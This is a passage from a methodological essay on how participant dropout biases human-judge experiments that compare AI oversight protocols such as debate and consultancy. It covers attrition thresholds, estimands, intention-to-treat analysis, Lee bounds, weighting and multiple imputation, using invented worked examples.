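With 30 judges, either test misses the problem nearly nine times in ten. If 3 of the 15 judges in the debate group dropped out, 10 of the 15 in the consultancy group would have to drop out before the difference became statistically significant. If 3 dropped out of debate and 6 out of consultancy, the p-value would be 0.43.

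A longer practice session helps only a little. Even if researchers knew every judge's true accuracy, the chance of detecting the five-point gap with 30 judges would rise only to about 19%, because the judges differ so much. A finding of "no significant difference between leavers and stayers" is therefore weak evidence that dropout did not bias the result. Reporting the size of the difference with its confidence interval is more useful. In the study of 30 judges, a measured gap of zero between the stayers in each arm would have a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, which is wider than debate's advantage.

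Even in large samples, baseline scores can match by coincidence, and judges may leave for a reason that did not affect their accuracy at the start. Ghanem and colleagues stress that passing a test does not establish the assumption behind a comparison, although failing one is clear evidence against it.

### Thresholds for acceptable dropout

Many reviewers apply a cut-off instead of testing for bias. The common version, given in *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials*, is that losing under 5% of participants may cause little bias, while losing 20% can threaten a trial's validity. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* calls this a rule of thumb and uses it to require that a study follow up at least 80% of participants across all arms combined.

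Arithmetic partly supports these numbers. If the judges who leave would have scored 20 points below those who stay, losing 5% of judges raises average accuracy by one point, and losing 20% raises it by four. But the rule doesn't account for the actual score gap between leavers and stayers, or for the difference in dropout between arms. If arm A loses 10% of its judges and arm B loses 30%, the study just meets the 80% requirement, yet B gains a false lead of 2.9 points if the extra leavers are weak.

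*Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults* used a far more lenient standard, accepting losses of up to 50% overall and a difference of up to 20 percentage points between groups. The invented study of 100 judges, which lost 20% from debate and 40% from consultancy, would meet that standard but fail the 20% rule.

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which rates education research, considers overall and differential attrition together. Version 5.0 of its handbook defines attrition as low if the expected bias is under 0.05 standard deviations. Reviewers use a cautious boundary when the intervention might affect who leaves, or when they cannot tell whether it does, and an optimistic boundary when it probably does not.

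| Overall attrition | Largest difference between arms, cautious | Largest difference between arms, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 points | 10.5 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |

The cautious boundary suits oversight studies because judges may quit if a protocol is confusing or tiring. The invented study had 30% attrition overall and a 20-point difference between groups, so it far exceeds both boundaries. With the same 30 losses, it would have met the cautious boundary only if the groups had lost 15 each, or 14 and 16. A study with high attrition can still earn the middle rating, "with reservations", if the participants who remained in each group were similar at baseline.

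The What Works Clearinghouse does not count removed participants as attrition if researchers based the removals on characteristics fixed before the intervention and applied the same criteria to both arms. If the intervention could have influenced the reason for removal, the Clearinghouse considers the random assignment compromised. Filling in missing scores with estimates does not lower the attrition rate, because the Clearinghouse still counts those participants as lost.

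This boundary has a better basis than the 20% rule. Deke and Chiang (2017) describe it as possibly the first use of model-based bounds supported by data in a federally sponsored evidence review. However, the model's assumptions come from trials in education, and judges may leave for different reasons. If the arms lose equal numbers of judges but different kinds of judges, as in the invented pattern with 20% dropout in each arm, the study passes easily. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that study's error of 2.5 points is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is five times the permitted bias.

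In a small study, one or two dropouts can also determine whether the result passes the boundary. With 15 judges in each arm, a single dropout makes the dropout rates differ by 6.7 percentage points, which is too much under the cautious standard. In Recchia and colleagues' first wave, three of 70 judges did not finish, and whether the study passes depends on how many dropped out of each arm, which was not reported. If there were 35 judges in each arm, a split of two and one would pass both boundaries, while losing all three from one arm would fail the cautious one.

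### When judges leave

A single dropout rate also doesn't show when people dropped out. Lo and colleagues recommend plotting attrition over time and provide a software package, attritevis, for doing so. The horizontal axis shows every item in the experiment in order, and the vertical axis shows how many people left at each item, or the share of remaining participants who did. Each arm has its own line, and a vertical mark shows when treatment began.

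In a study of judges, the horizontal axis could show the sessions and the questions within them. Suppose that, in the invented example, 7 of the 11 judges who dropped out of the consultancy arm left after session one, while the debate arm lost one judge after each of its first five sessions. Consultancy would then have lost 16% of the judges present at session one before the next session, and debate 2%. This would suggest that judges disliked their first encounter with a consultant, whereas a steady loss in both arms would fit fatigue or scheduling problems better.

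Lo and colleagues also plot each participant as a separate row. In one of their invented examples, a block of people with consecutive enrolment numbers all drop out of the treatment group, which could indicate a temporary technical fault. A plot cannot confirm such an explanation, so researchers still need to ask people why they left.

### What a paper should disclose

Authors often leave out the information readers need for any of these checks. Lo and colleagues examined 131 articles in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and found that 60% never mentioned attrition. Of the 33 articles that reported some attrition, only three clearly analysed and accounted for it.

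Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a detailed reporting standard for medical research, ask authors for a flow diagram that follows each arm through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. For each arm, authors should report how many people were randomly assigned, how many received the intended intervention and how many were analysed, along with all losses and exclusions after assignment and the reasons for them. They should also explain how they handled missing data. The standard covers only reporting, so a study can follow it completely and still be seriously biased.

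The accompanying *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes participants who were lost from those the researchers excluded, and recommends comparing the characteristics of participants with and without missing data. One of its examples of good reporting shows why attendance matters. In one arm of an exercise trial, 96% of patients completed the first session but only 79% completed the treatment.

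Oversight studies need a few additions because judges work over many sessions and their skill affects the result. The example table below uses the invented study of 100 judges. Its practice session, held before random assignment, had 20 questions and used the same protocol for everyone.

| What to report | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 50 | 50 |
| No-shows | 4 | 6 |
| Present in sessions 1 to 6 | 46, 45, 44, 43, 42, 41 | 44, 37, 35, 34, 33, 33 |
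| Average sessions completed per assigned judge | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Dropped out after starting | 5 | 11 |
| Reasons for dropping out | 2 timetable, 2 too long, 1 unknown | 5 too difficult, 2 timetable, 2 too long, 2 unknown |
| Removed by researchers | 1 for using an outside chatbot | 2 for using an outside chatbot, 1 for passing the work to someone else |
| Completers kept in the analysis | 40 | 30 |
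| Questions skipped in sessions attended | 52 of 2,610 (2%) | 130 of 2,160 (6%) |
| Practice accuracy, judges kept | 71% | 73% |
| Practice accuracy, judges lost or removed | 67% | 66% |
| First-session accuracy, reached session 6 | 74% (41 judges) | 67% (33 judges) |
| First-session accuracy, dropped out | 66% (5 judges) | 60% (11 judges) |

In both arms, the judges who left had been less accurate in the first session than those who stayed, and consultancy lost more judges. Consultancy's remaining judges were also two points more accurate during practice than debate's, so debate's measured lead may be about two points too small. The 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly five points in debate's favour to nine in consultancy's, so we can't tell from the table how large the error is. The reasons for the removals also matter, since judges may have turned to an outside chatbot because they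 found consultancy difficult.

Lo and colleagues note that some survey companies supply data only on people who finish a study. They advise researchers to negotiate before the study begins for at least basic details about those who start and then leave.

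## Whose accuracy should be estimated, and what does intention-to-treat add?

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 judges to each of two invented protocols. Protocol A keeps 80 of its judges, who are right 80% of the time. Protocol B keeps 95, who are right 78% of the time. Among the judges who remain, A is two points better. If every leaver counts as a coin flip, B is better:

A: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 74.0%

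B: 0.95 × 78% + 0.05 × 50% = 76.6%

Both calculations are correct, and a larger study would not show which one to report. The researchers have to decide whose accuracy they want to know and how to count participants who drop out. That decision defines the estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate.

### Four estimands for the same two protocols

The usual vocabulary comes from drug trials, particularly *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which the FDA, the US drug regulator, adopted from an international council of regulators and drug companies. In this framework, an estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome recorded for each person and the summary used to compare groups.

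Researchers must also decide how to treat intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, a judge may give up on the debate and start guessing. Leaving the study is different because it produces missing data. Many judges who quit will have abandoned the protocol before they stopped giving verdicts.

To see how much the choice of estimand matters, suppose that 80 of every 100 judges would stay under either protocol, 15 would stay only under B, and 5 would leave under either. Suppose also that the 20 who would leave under A would be right 70% of the time under either protocol if they kept judging. B's 95 remaining judges average 78%, so the 80 who would stay under either protocol must average 79.5% under B.

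| Whose accuracy | Oversight question | E9(R1) strategy | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned, with leavers as coin flips | How good are the verdicts if we give everyone this protocol and some people quit? | Composite variable | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Completers | How accurate are the people still judging at the end? | None | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Everyone, had nobody left | How accurate would the whole group be if we could keep them all? | Hypothetical | 78.0% | 77.6% |
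| Judges who would stay under either protocol | Which protocol works better for people who can put up with both? | Principal stratum | 80.0% | 79.5% |

B's lead among everyone assigned would justify choosing B for a workforce recruited and treated in the same way, but it would not show that B makes arguments easier to judge. B is slightly worse at that in this example and leads only because fewer people quit. The strategy is "composite" because it makes quitting part of the outcome. If the people who quit had still given verdicts, the researchers could have used those instead, which the FDA calls a "treatment policy" strategy.

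A leads by two points among completers mostly because B's panel includes 15 weaker judges who would have dropped out under A. Bai and colleagues note that comparing completers gives the average effect for people who stay if each person would make the same choice to stay or leave in either arm.

An estimate of how accurate judges would have been if nobody had dropped out is useful to someone who expects to solve the dropout problem, but the answer depends on how they would solve it. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) discusses an asthma drug that patients might stop taking because of headaches. Giving them a painkiller, lowering the dose and having them continue regardless could all lead to different results. Similarly, researchers might keep judges by paying them more or by halving the length of each session, and shorter sessions could change accuracy as well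 as retention. Whatever the method, researchers have to estimate the missing scores of the judges who left.

The last estimand compares the same kind of judge under both protocols, but nobody can pick these judges out at recruitment. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) that such results are therefore of no direct use to decision makers. Lee bounds can give a range for the effect on these judges without identifying them.

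Exclusions are easier to justify when the assigned arm doesn't affect who drops out. Kahan and colleagues describe FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations were likely to be cancelled after random assignment, for reasons unrelated to the fluids. The researchers could leave those patients out, since the same people would have missed surgery in either arm. Researchers can likewise exclude no-shows who never learned which arm they were in.

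E9(R1) has one more strategy, "while on treatment", which uses only results from before the event. For judges, this could mean averaging the verdicts they gave before leaving. Kahan and colleagues point out that this strategy can compare arms at different times. If judges improve with practice, the protocol that loses people early will have a larger share of its verdicts from beginners. Hernán and colleagues object that the strategy is a rule for handling data and leaves the estimand undefined.

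### Should a study count the judges who leave?

Some argue that the retained panel is the relevant population because real overseers are also selected and quit. A company that employs judges would test them, dismiss the worst and lose others to better jobs, and it would want to know how accurate the remaining staff are. On this view, Khan and colleagues' removal of nine of their 30 recruits made the study more realistic. The FDA likewise says that researchers should not regard intercurrent events, such as patients stopping treatment, as a drawback to avoid. These events also happen in ordinary practice, so preventing them in a trial can make its results less applicable.

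The opposing argument is that the panel's accuracy does not reflect the burden of using a protocol that drives judges away. To finish with 100 judges, an organisation would need to recruit about 125 people for protocol A and 105 for protocol B. It would also need to train the extra recruits and find someone to judge the questions that leavers abandoned. Similarly, the FDA says that a patient's inability to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the patient cannot do well on it. Kahan and colleagues imagine a drug that helps a small group but has side effects so severe that most patients stop taking it. The result for people who can tolerate the drug would look good, but doctors who acted on it would harm most of their patients.

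Drug trials are an imperfect guide here. A patient who stops treatment is still ill, so a result that excludes them ignores someone the drug was supposed to help. A judge's role is to supply verdicts, and another judge may be able to do that instead. For an organisation with a large pool of freelancers, the retained panel's accuracy and the cost of recruiting it may be all that matters. If only a few surgeons are qualified to check an AI system's surgical advice, losing a fifth of them is much more serious, and the accuracy of everyone assigned is a better guide.

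The argument for the retained panel also depends on the study's judges leaving for much the same reasons as real overseers would. Freelancers who abandon a badly paid task may tell us little about salaried staff. The two panels may also contain different kinds of people, so the accuracy of everyone assigned is the safer main estimand for comparing protocols, with the completers' accuracy and the retention rate reported beside it. The FDA recommends similar supplementary measures, such as the proportion of people in each arm who needed extra medication.

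### How intention-to-treat analysis works

In the earlier invented study, which assigned 50 judges to debate and 50 to consultancy, an intention-to-treat analysis would have four steps.

1. List all 100 judges, including the ten who never started.
2. Keep each judge in the assigned arm. Someone who ignored the debaters and asked an outside chatbot still counts under debate.
3. Obtain verdicts from all 100 on every planned question, whether or not they are still following the protocol.
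4. Compare the average accuracy of the two groups of 50.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever happens afterwards. Hernán and colleagues write that it needs essentially no assumptions if no results are missing. They add that it still measures the effect of assignment correctly when people ignore the protocol, so they reject the common complaint that it is then biased towards zero.

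Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, separate two principles of intention-to-treat: analysing people in their assigned groups and having outcomes for all of them. Some researchers use the term when they have followed only one. A study that kept judges in their assigned arms but analysed only the 41 and 33 who reached session six would follow the first principle but not the second.

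A per-protocol analysis includes only the people who followed the plan closely enough, which in this study means 40 debate judges and 30 consultancy judges. This analysis is easy to confuse with the per-protocol effect, which Hernán and colleagues define as the effect if everybody had followed the plan, not the effect among those who did. To estimate the per-protocol effect, researchers have to adjust for whatever makes some people both more likely to follow the plan and more likely to do well.

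They also need a plan that specifies when stopping is allowed. In Hernán and colleagues' example, a patient who stops a drug because of serious side effects is still following a plan that tells patients to stop in that situation. An oversight protocol could likewise tell judges to pass on a question they still cannot follow after three rounds, so a judge who then passed would be following the protocol.

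A long experiment with AI shows how the choice of which participants to analyze can affect a result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work on laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Everyone had internet access, and the study ran for 39 sessions over eight weeks. Twenty-five participants left early or missed more than four sessions. The table shows the results for one task.

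| People analysed | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The per-protocol result is statistically significant and the intention-to-treat result is not, although the ratio hardly changes. The published figures imply that the per-protocol analysis dropped 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the other, including two in each arm who had succeeded. Such balanced losses make serious bias less likely, but the people who attended regularly may still have differed between arms. The arms did not differ significantly on the trial's main outcome, completing a sequence of three tasks.

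"Modified" intention-to-treat has no fixed meaning. *Modified versus standard intention-to-treat reporting* (2011) classified 56 trials as using a modified version, though 32 of these were reported simply as "intention-to-treat". In 17 of the 56, researchers had excluded people who provided no measurements after the start. The same rule would remove the ten no-shows from the invented study, leaving 46 and 44.

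Some modifications are much larger. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a trial whose "modified intention-to-treat" analysis included only people measured both at the start and at 36 weeks. In an oversight study, that would come close to analysing only completers. The guidance advises authors to avoid the labels "modified intention-to-treat" and "per protocol" and to state exactly whom they analysed.

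Intention-to-treat determines which judges to compare, but it doesn't supply verdicts they never gave. Researchers can estimate the missing verdicts and keep all 100 judges in the analysis, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cautions that this avoids bias only under strong assumptions. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* (2011), which concerns an online alcohol trial, says there is no universal agreement on how to apply intention-to-treat when outcomes are missing.

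The way researchers fill in missing data can change the estimand. In the asthma trial that Kahan and colleagues discuss, the researchers described their analysis as intention-to-treat, but they discarded measurements taken after patients stopped the drug or needed emergency treatment, and used a statistical model that implicitly filled them in. They therefore estimated what would have happened if everyone had stayed on the drug and nobody had needed emergency treatment. Researchers who deleted the verdicts of judges who had abandoned debate, then modelled the missing scores, would change their estimand in the same way.

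### Measuring judges after they abandon the protocol

The best remedy is to have fewer missing verdicts. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, says researchers can avoid attrition bias by obtaining and analysing every participant's outcomes, whether or not the participant followed the plan. In an oversight study, a judge who cannot face another consultancy could skip the rest but stay in the study. The researchers could then ask the judge to read only the AI system's answer to each remaining question and give a verdict, or ask for verdicts on only the final session's questions.

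If most judges agree, the remaining gaps may do little harm. But researchers who stop collecting data when someone abandons the protocol may have to assume that those who left would have done as well as those who continued. The FDA considers that assumption often implausible.

The alternative researchers offer should resemble what would happen in real use. If staff who gave up on a consultancy would normally ask a colleague, a study that has them read only the AI's answer will not show how well the organisation would do. Kahan and colleagues make the same point about treatment policy estimands, which describe routine practice only if the intercurrent event would also happen there.

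### What is an absent verdict worth?

Some judges will not answer any more questions, so researchers also need to decide in advance how to count a missing verdict. Hong and colleagues treated people who left early as not having completed the tasks. That is reasonable when the outcome is task completion, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. As a precedent for scoring uncertainty at chance level, Recchia and colleagues preregistered that a final probability of exactly 50% would count as half a correct answer.

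Each value defines a different estimand, as Kahan and colleagues point out, and the choice can change which protocol wins.

| What happens when a leaver's verdict is needed | Accuracy | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, and this counts as a failure | 0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| The organisation picks an answer at random | 50% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| The leaver answers without the protocol | 60% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
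| The organisation accepts the AI's answer | 75% | 79.0% | 77.9% |

A overtakes B once the value exceeds about 67%. The 75% in the last row is how often GPT-4's answers were right in Recchia and colleagues' main study. In a consultancy experiment where the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, accepting its answer would be right only 50% of the time, the same as chance. Chance is therefore a sensible default for balanced questions with two answers, but researchers should replace it if they know what the organisation would do without a verdict. With four equally likely answers, chance would be 25%.

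A fixed value should replace only the missing verdicts. If a judge got 70% of the first half of the questions right and then left, counting the second half as coin flips gives that judge 60%. Treating all of a leaver's questions as coin flips, as in the opening example, makes sense if the judge left before giving any verdicts or if the study measures only the last session.

The definition of an absent verdict should also be the same in both arms. "No verdict by the deadline" fits any protocol, whereas "refused to question the consultant" can happen only under consultancy. Researchers may want to treat verdicts lost to a server failure differently from those lost because a judge found the arguments too hard, and the FDA allows different strategies for different events. Researchers need to write the rules for each kind of loss before seeing the results, because otherwise they could excuse the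 losses that hurt their preferred protocol.

Entering absent verdicts as 50% works badly for measuring calibration. A 50% forecast on balanced questions is right half the time, so a protocol could appear better calibrated because more of its judges left. The log score in Michael and colleagues' study avoids this problem, since an absent verdict entered as 50% would score −1, the same score a judge who learned nothing would get.

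A single figure also doesn't show how much of a protocol's lead comes from accuracy and how much from retention. In the opening example, if the remaining judges' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, neither A's two-point lead among them nor B's 2.6-point lead overall would be statistically significant. The difference in dropout, 20 judges against 5, would be significant (p < 0.01), so the study's firmest finding would be that protocol A loses more judges.

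### Replacing judges who leave

Researchers often recruit new judges to fill the gaps. If protocol A's replacements leave at the same rate as its original judges, bringing the panel back to 100 will take about 25 more recruits. Protocol B will need about five. The paper could then report 100 judges in each arm, with accuracies of 80% and 78%, as if no one had dropped out.

Replacing judges who leave makes these averages more precise, but they still describe only those who stay. An intention-to-treat analysis would include everyone assigned, about 125 judges for A and 105 for B. If those who leave are scored at 50%, as if guessing, accuracy would again be 74.0% for A and 76.6% for B.

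If researchers put new judges straight into the arm with vacancies, those judges are not randomly assigned and may differ from the original recruits. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each new group across both arms, as Recchia and colleagues did in their enlarged second wave. If pay or instructions change between waves, as theirs did, researchers should compare the arms within each wave before averaging the results across waves.

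An organisation that always replaces leavers may care about the accuracy of each position on the panel, whoever fills it. Researchers could then assign positions to protocols and count every verdict from each position, including those of replacements. Suppose judges under A average 75% in their first three sessions and 85% in the next three, while judges under B average 73% and 83%. If every leaver goes after session three and a beginner immediately replaces them, an interrupted position averages 75% under A and 73% under B. With 20 interruptions in A and 5 in B, the panels average 79.0% and 77.8%. A stays ahead because each departure loses the organisation a judge's experience but no verdicts, although the organisation must recruit and train four times as many replacements under A.

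## How can missing judgements be handled in the analysis?

Methods for handling missing judgements differ mainly in how much they assume about the judges who left. Methods that assume little usually give a wide range of possible results, while those that assume a lot give a single figure that may be wrong. White (2011) notes in *Strategies for handling missing data in randomised trials* that no analysis can restore the statistical power lost to missing data.

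### Worst-case bounds

In the example with protocols A and B, A kept 80 of its 100 judges, who averaged 80%. If the 20 missing judges would have got every question wrong, the whole group's accuracy would be 0.80 × 80% = 64%. If they would have got everything right, it would be 84%. With f as the share who stay and m as their average accuracy, the bounds are

lowest = f × m

highest = f × m + (1 − f)

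The range is always as wide as the share of missing judges. Protocol B kept 95 judges, who averaged 78%, so its accuracy lies between 74.1% and 79.1%. To compare the protocols, researchers subtract B's highest value from A's lowest, and B's lowest from A's highest. A could be from 15.1 points worse than B to 9.9 points better.

These bounds need no assumption about why judges left, so a wrong assumption about this cannot invalidate them, as it can with other methods. But they are often too wide to be useful. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, calculated them for Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people who had jobs, and four years after random assignment more than 40% of the sample had no job. The worst-case bounds for the programme's effect on wages ran from −75% to +80%.

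Researchers can narrow the range by counting missing verdicts instead of missing judges. In the invented study of 100 judges, 20% of the debate arm and 40% of the consultancy arm left before finishing, which makes the range for the difference 60 points wide. But many of those judges gave some verdicts before they left. Only 14.7% of verdicts in the debate arm and 32.3% in the consultancy arm are missing, so counting verdicts shrinks the range to 47 points.

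Some judges may also be missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops bounds for data that mix these losses with outcome-related ones. Suppose a server fault removed ten of A's 20 missing judges at random. The other 90 are still a fair sample of the group, and only ten of them lack results, so A's accuracy lies between 71.1% and 82.2%.

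Another option is to assume that the missing judges would have done at least as well as chance. Accuracy then lies between 74.0% and 84.0% for A and between 76.6% and 79.1% for B, and the difference (A minus B) lies between −5.1 and +7.4 points. This assumption fails if a protocol misleads people, since a judge who is usually persuaded by the wrong debater will do worse than chance.

### Lee bounds

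Lee's method gives a narrower range by assuming that a protocol affects staying in only one direction. Here, any judge who would stay under A would also stay under B. B's 95 judges then include 80 who would have stayed under either protocol and 15 who would have left A. Researchers can't tell which 15 these are, so they compare the protocols twice, first excluding the 15 judges with the highest results in B and then the 15 with the lowest.

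1. Remove B's 15 least accurate judges. If they average 60%, the remaining 80 average 81.4%, and A minus B is −1.4 points.
2. Put them back and remove B's 15 most accurate judges. If they average 96%, the remaining 80 average 74.6%, and A minus B is +5.4 points.

The share to remove is the difference between the two retention rates divided by the higher one, here (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.95 = 15.8%. The range from −1.4 to +5.4 accounts for dropout but not for sampling error. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +9.

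The result describes only the judges who would stay under either protocol. It does not show how accurate the judges who left would have been, so it cannot replace an estimate for all the judges assigned to a protocol.

The width of Lee bounds depends much more on the difference in retention rates between the two groups than on total dropout. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the programme's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%. The programme had barely changed the share of people in work at that point, so the method trimmed almost nobody.

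This precision depends on the assumption about direction, known as monotonicity. Lee notes that it could fail in Job Corps, where job-search advice might help some people into work and lead others to leave work for further education. It also fails in the earlier example, in which each arm lost 20% of its judges, but different kinds of judges. Because the retention rates are equal, the method trims nobody and gives the false difference of 2.5 points with no allowance for uncertainty from dropout.

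Researchers cannot test monotonicity from outcomes and dropout alone. When retention is equal, they can at least compare the remaining judges' baseline scores, which should match if the assumption holds. If the two retention rates add up to more than 100%, they can also drop the assumption by using a method by Zhang and Rubin that Lee describes. In the example, B lost only five judges, so at most five of A's 80 would have left B, and at most 20 of B's 95 would have left A. Researchers therefore trim five judges from A and 20 from B, from opposite ends of the score range. With plausible scores for the trimmed judges, the range, previously −1.4 to +5.4, widens to about −3.5 to +8.2.

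Baseline scores can narrow the range, and *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how to trim separately within groups of similar people. In the earlier example, arm A keeps 90% of its judges, while arm B keeps 90% of the stronger ones but only half of the weaker ones. Ordinary Lee bounds put B's lead between 0 and 5.7 points. If a practice test had identified the weaker judges perfectly, all the trimming would happen among them, and the bounds would shrink to the correct answer of zero. A real test would identify them less well and narrow the range less. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) adds that monotonicity may sometimes be believable only among people with the same background characteristics.

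The method gives wider bounds when each judge contributes a single right-or-wrong verdict, because every trimmed result is then either 0% or 100%. If B's 95 judges gave one verdict each and 74 were right, trimming 15 would put B's accuracy between 73.8% and 92.5%, and A's lead between −12.5 and +6.3 points.

The same problem arises in *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave anonymous upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. It lost 32.8% of the control group and 28.5% of the group that received two upvotes, and the paper reports that the effects held under Lee bounds. That is hard to reconcile with the published percentages. About 18% of the upvoted group later answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the control group. Trimming 6% of the upvoted group, all from people who answered, would reduce its figure to about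 13%.

In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the treatment lowered scores on one task by 5.0 points. This result is firm because the bounds after trimming 24% of the control group were both negative, at −7.0 and −3.3. The treatment raised scores on another task by 0.8, but trimming 29% gave bounds of −1.6 and +1.9, which leave the direction of the effect uncertain. The researchers also considered monotonicity less certain for that task.

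### Lee bounds in the misinformation experiment

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports the dropout analysis closest to what an oversight study would need. The study divided American adults into five arms. One arm read a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies found in false claims, one read a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, one read both, one answered a question about accuracy, and one read nothing. All participants then rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was the discernment gap, a participant's average rating of true claims minus their average rating of false ones.

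| Arm | Assigned | Left | Left before rating any claim | Analysed | Average discernment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 169 | 14 | 11 | 155 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 169 | 14 | 11 | 155 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy question | 165 | 11 | 10 | 154 | 2.17 |
| Strategy briefing | 168 | 28 | 25 | 140 | 2.15 |
| Strategy briefing and reminder | 169 | 24 | 17 | 145 | 2.28 |

In total, 91 of 840 people left. The table omits nine submissions that the researchers excluded, including three from people who used a leaked link.

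The researchers assumed that a briefing could only discourage people from finishing, so everyone who finished in the arm given the briefing with the reminder would also have finished in an arm without the strategy briefing. The reminder arm retained 85.8% of its participants, compared with 91.7% in each of the two comparison arms, so the researchers trimmed ten of the 155 people in each comparison arm.

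| Briefing and reminder compared with | Measured difference | Lee bounds | 95% confidence interval for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | +0.23 | +0.05 to +0.43 | −0.28 to +0.76 |
| Reminder only | +0.32 | +0.12 to +0.50 | −0.20 to +0.82 |

Both pairs of bounds are above zero, so if the assumption is right, unequal dropout alone did not create the apparent benefit. Chance still could have, because neither difference was statistically significant even before the trimming, and allowing for dropout made the confidence interval for the comparison with no briefing about 50% wider. The assumption seems reasonable for a long briefing, although some people may have stayed because the briefing made the task more interesting to them.

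The researchers calculated these bounds only for results across all claims. Their more encouraging finding was a gain of 0.42 on claims that participants found unfamiliar, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Trimming lowered the overall difference by 0.18 in the worst case. If it lowered this gain by the same amount, the gain would be about 0.24 and no longer significant.

A few people can affect a result substantially. On another of their measures, the chance that a participant would rate a true claim above a false one, the p-value for the comparison with no briefing was 0.20 before the researchers excluded the three people with the leaked link and 0.047 after.

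### Weighting the judges who stay

Lee bounds can be calculated without knowing anything about the leavers. If researchers recorded the characteristics that made judges leave, they can use inverse probability weighting to get a single estimate. They estimate each judge's chance of staying from those characteristics, X, and give each remaining judge a weight of one divided by that chance:

w = 1 / P(stay | X)

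estimate = sum of (w × accuracy) / sum of w

In session two of the six-session cohort, 35 of the 50 weaker judges and 45 of the 50 stronger judges are present, and their unweighted average is 71.3%. Each weaker judge had a 70% chance of staying and gets a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Each stronger judge had a 90% chance and gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. With these weights, each group counts as 50 judges again, and the weighted average is the correct 70%.

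If nobody recorded skill, the only available estimate of each judge's chance of staying is 80%, so all the weights are equal and the average stays at 71.3%. If judges left because of their true skill, but researchers knew only each judge's score on ten questions in session one, weighting by that score would give about 70.8%. The ten-question score is too noisy to remove more than about a third of the error.

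The method needs the results to be missing at random given the recorded data. It also needs every kind of judge to have some chance of staying, a condition that *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) calls overlap. If all judges who score below six out of ten leave, weighting cannot correct for the loss because no low scorers remain to represent them.

For later sessions, researchers multiply the probabilities of staying from each session to the next. *Inverse probability weighting for auxiliary variable dependent sampling in observational studies* (2026), a paper on long COVID research, suggests fitting regression models for attendance and completion at each visit. By session six of the cohort, a weaker judge's chance of remaining is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so each one who remains counts as about six people. The weighted average is correct in expectation,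 but the 38 remaining judges provide only about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

When Costello and colleagues weighted their follow-up surveys in this way, they could correct only for what they had measured about the people who did not return.

### Filling in scores by multiple imputation

Researchers can estimate the missing scores instead of reweighting the judges who stayed. *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* describes the usual steps.

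1. Fit a model that predicts scores from the recorded data, such as the study arm, practice score and earlier sessions.
2. Draw a plausible value for every missing score, including random variation, and repeat this to create several complete datasets.
3. Analyse each dataset separately.
4. Combine the results using Rubin's rules.

The combined estimate is the average of the separate estimates. Its variance is W + (1 + 1/k) × B, where W is the average variance within the datasets, B is the variance between their estimates, and k is the number of datasets. Suppose five datasets give debate a lead of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points, each with a standard error of 3. The combined lead is 9 points. W is 9 and B is 2.5, so the total variance is 12 and the standard error is about 3.5. Filling in each missing score only once would ignore the variation between datasets and make the result look too precise.

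Multiple imputation, as usually applied, assumes that results are missing at random. It would fail for Ines, the judge who scored well until she could no longer follow the arguments, because it would give her a good score for the session she missed. No-shows have no judging record, so unless they took a practice test, imputation can do little more than assign them scores typical of their arm.

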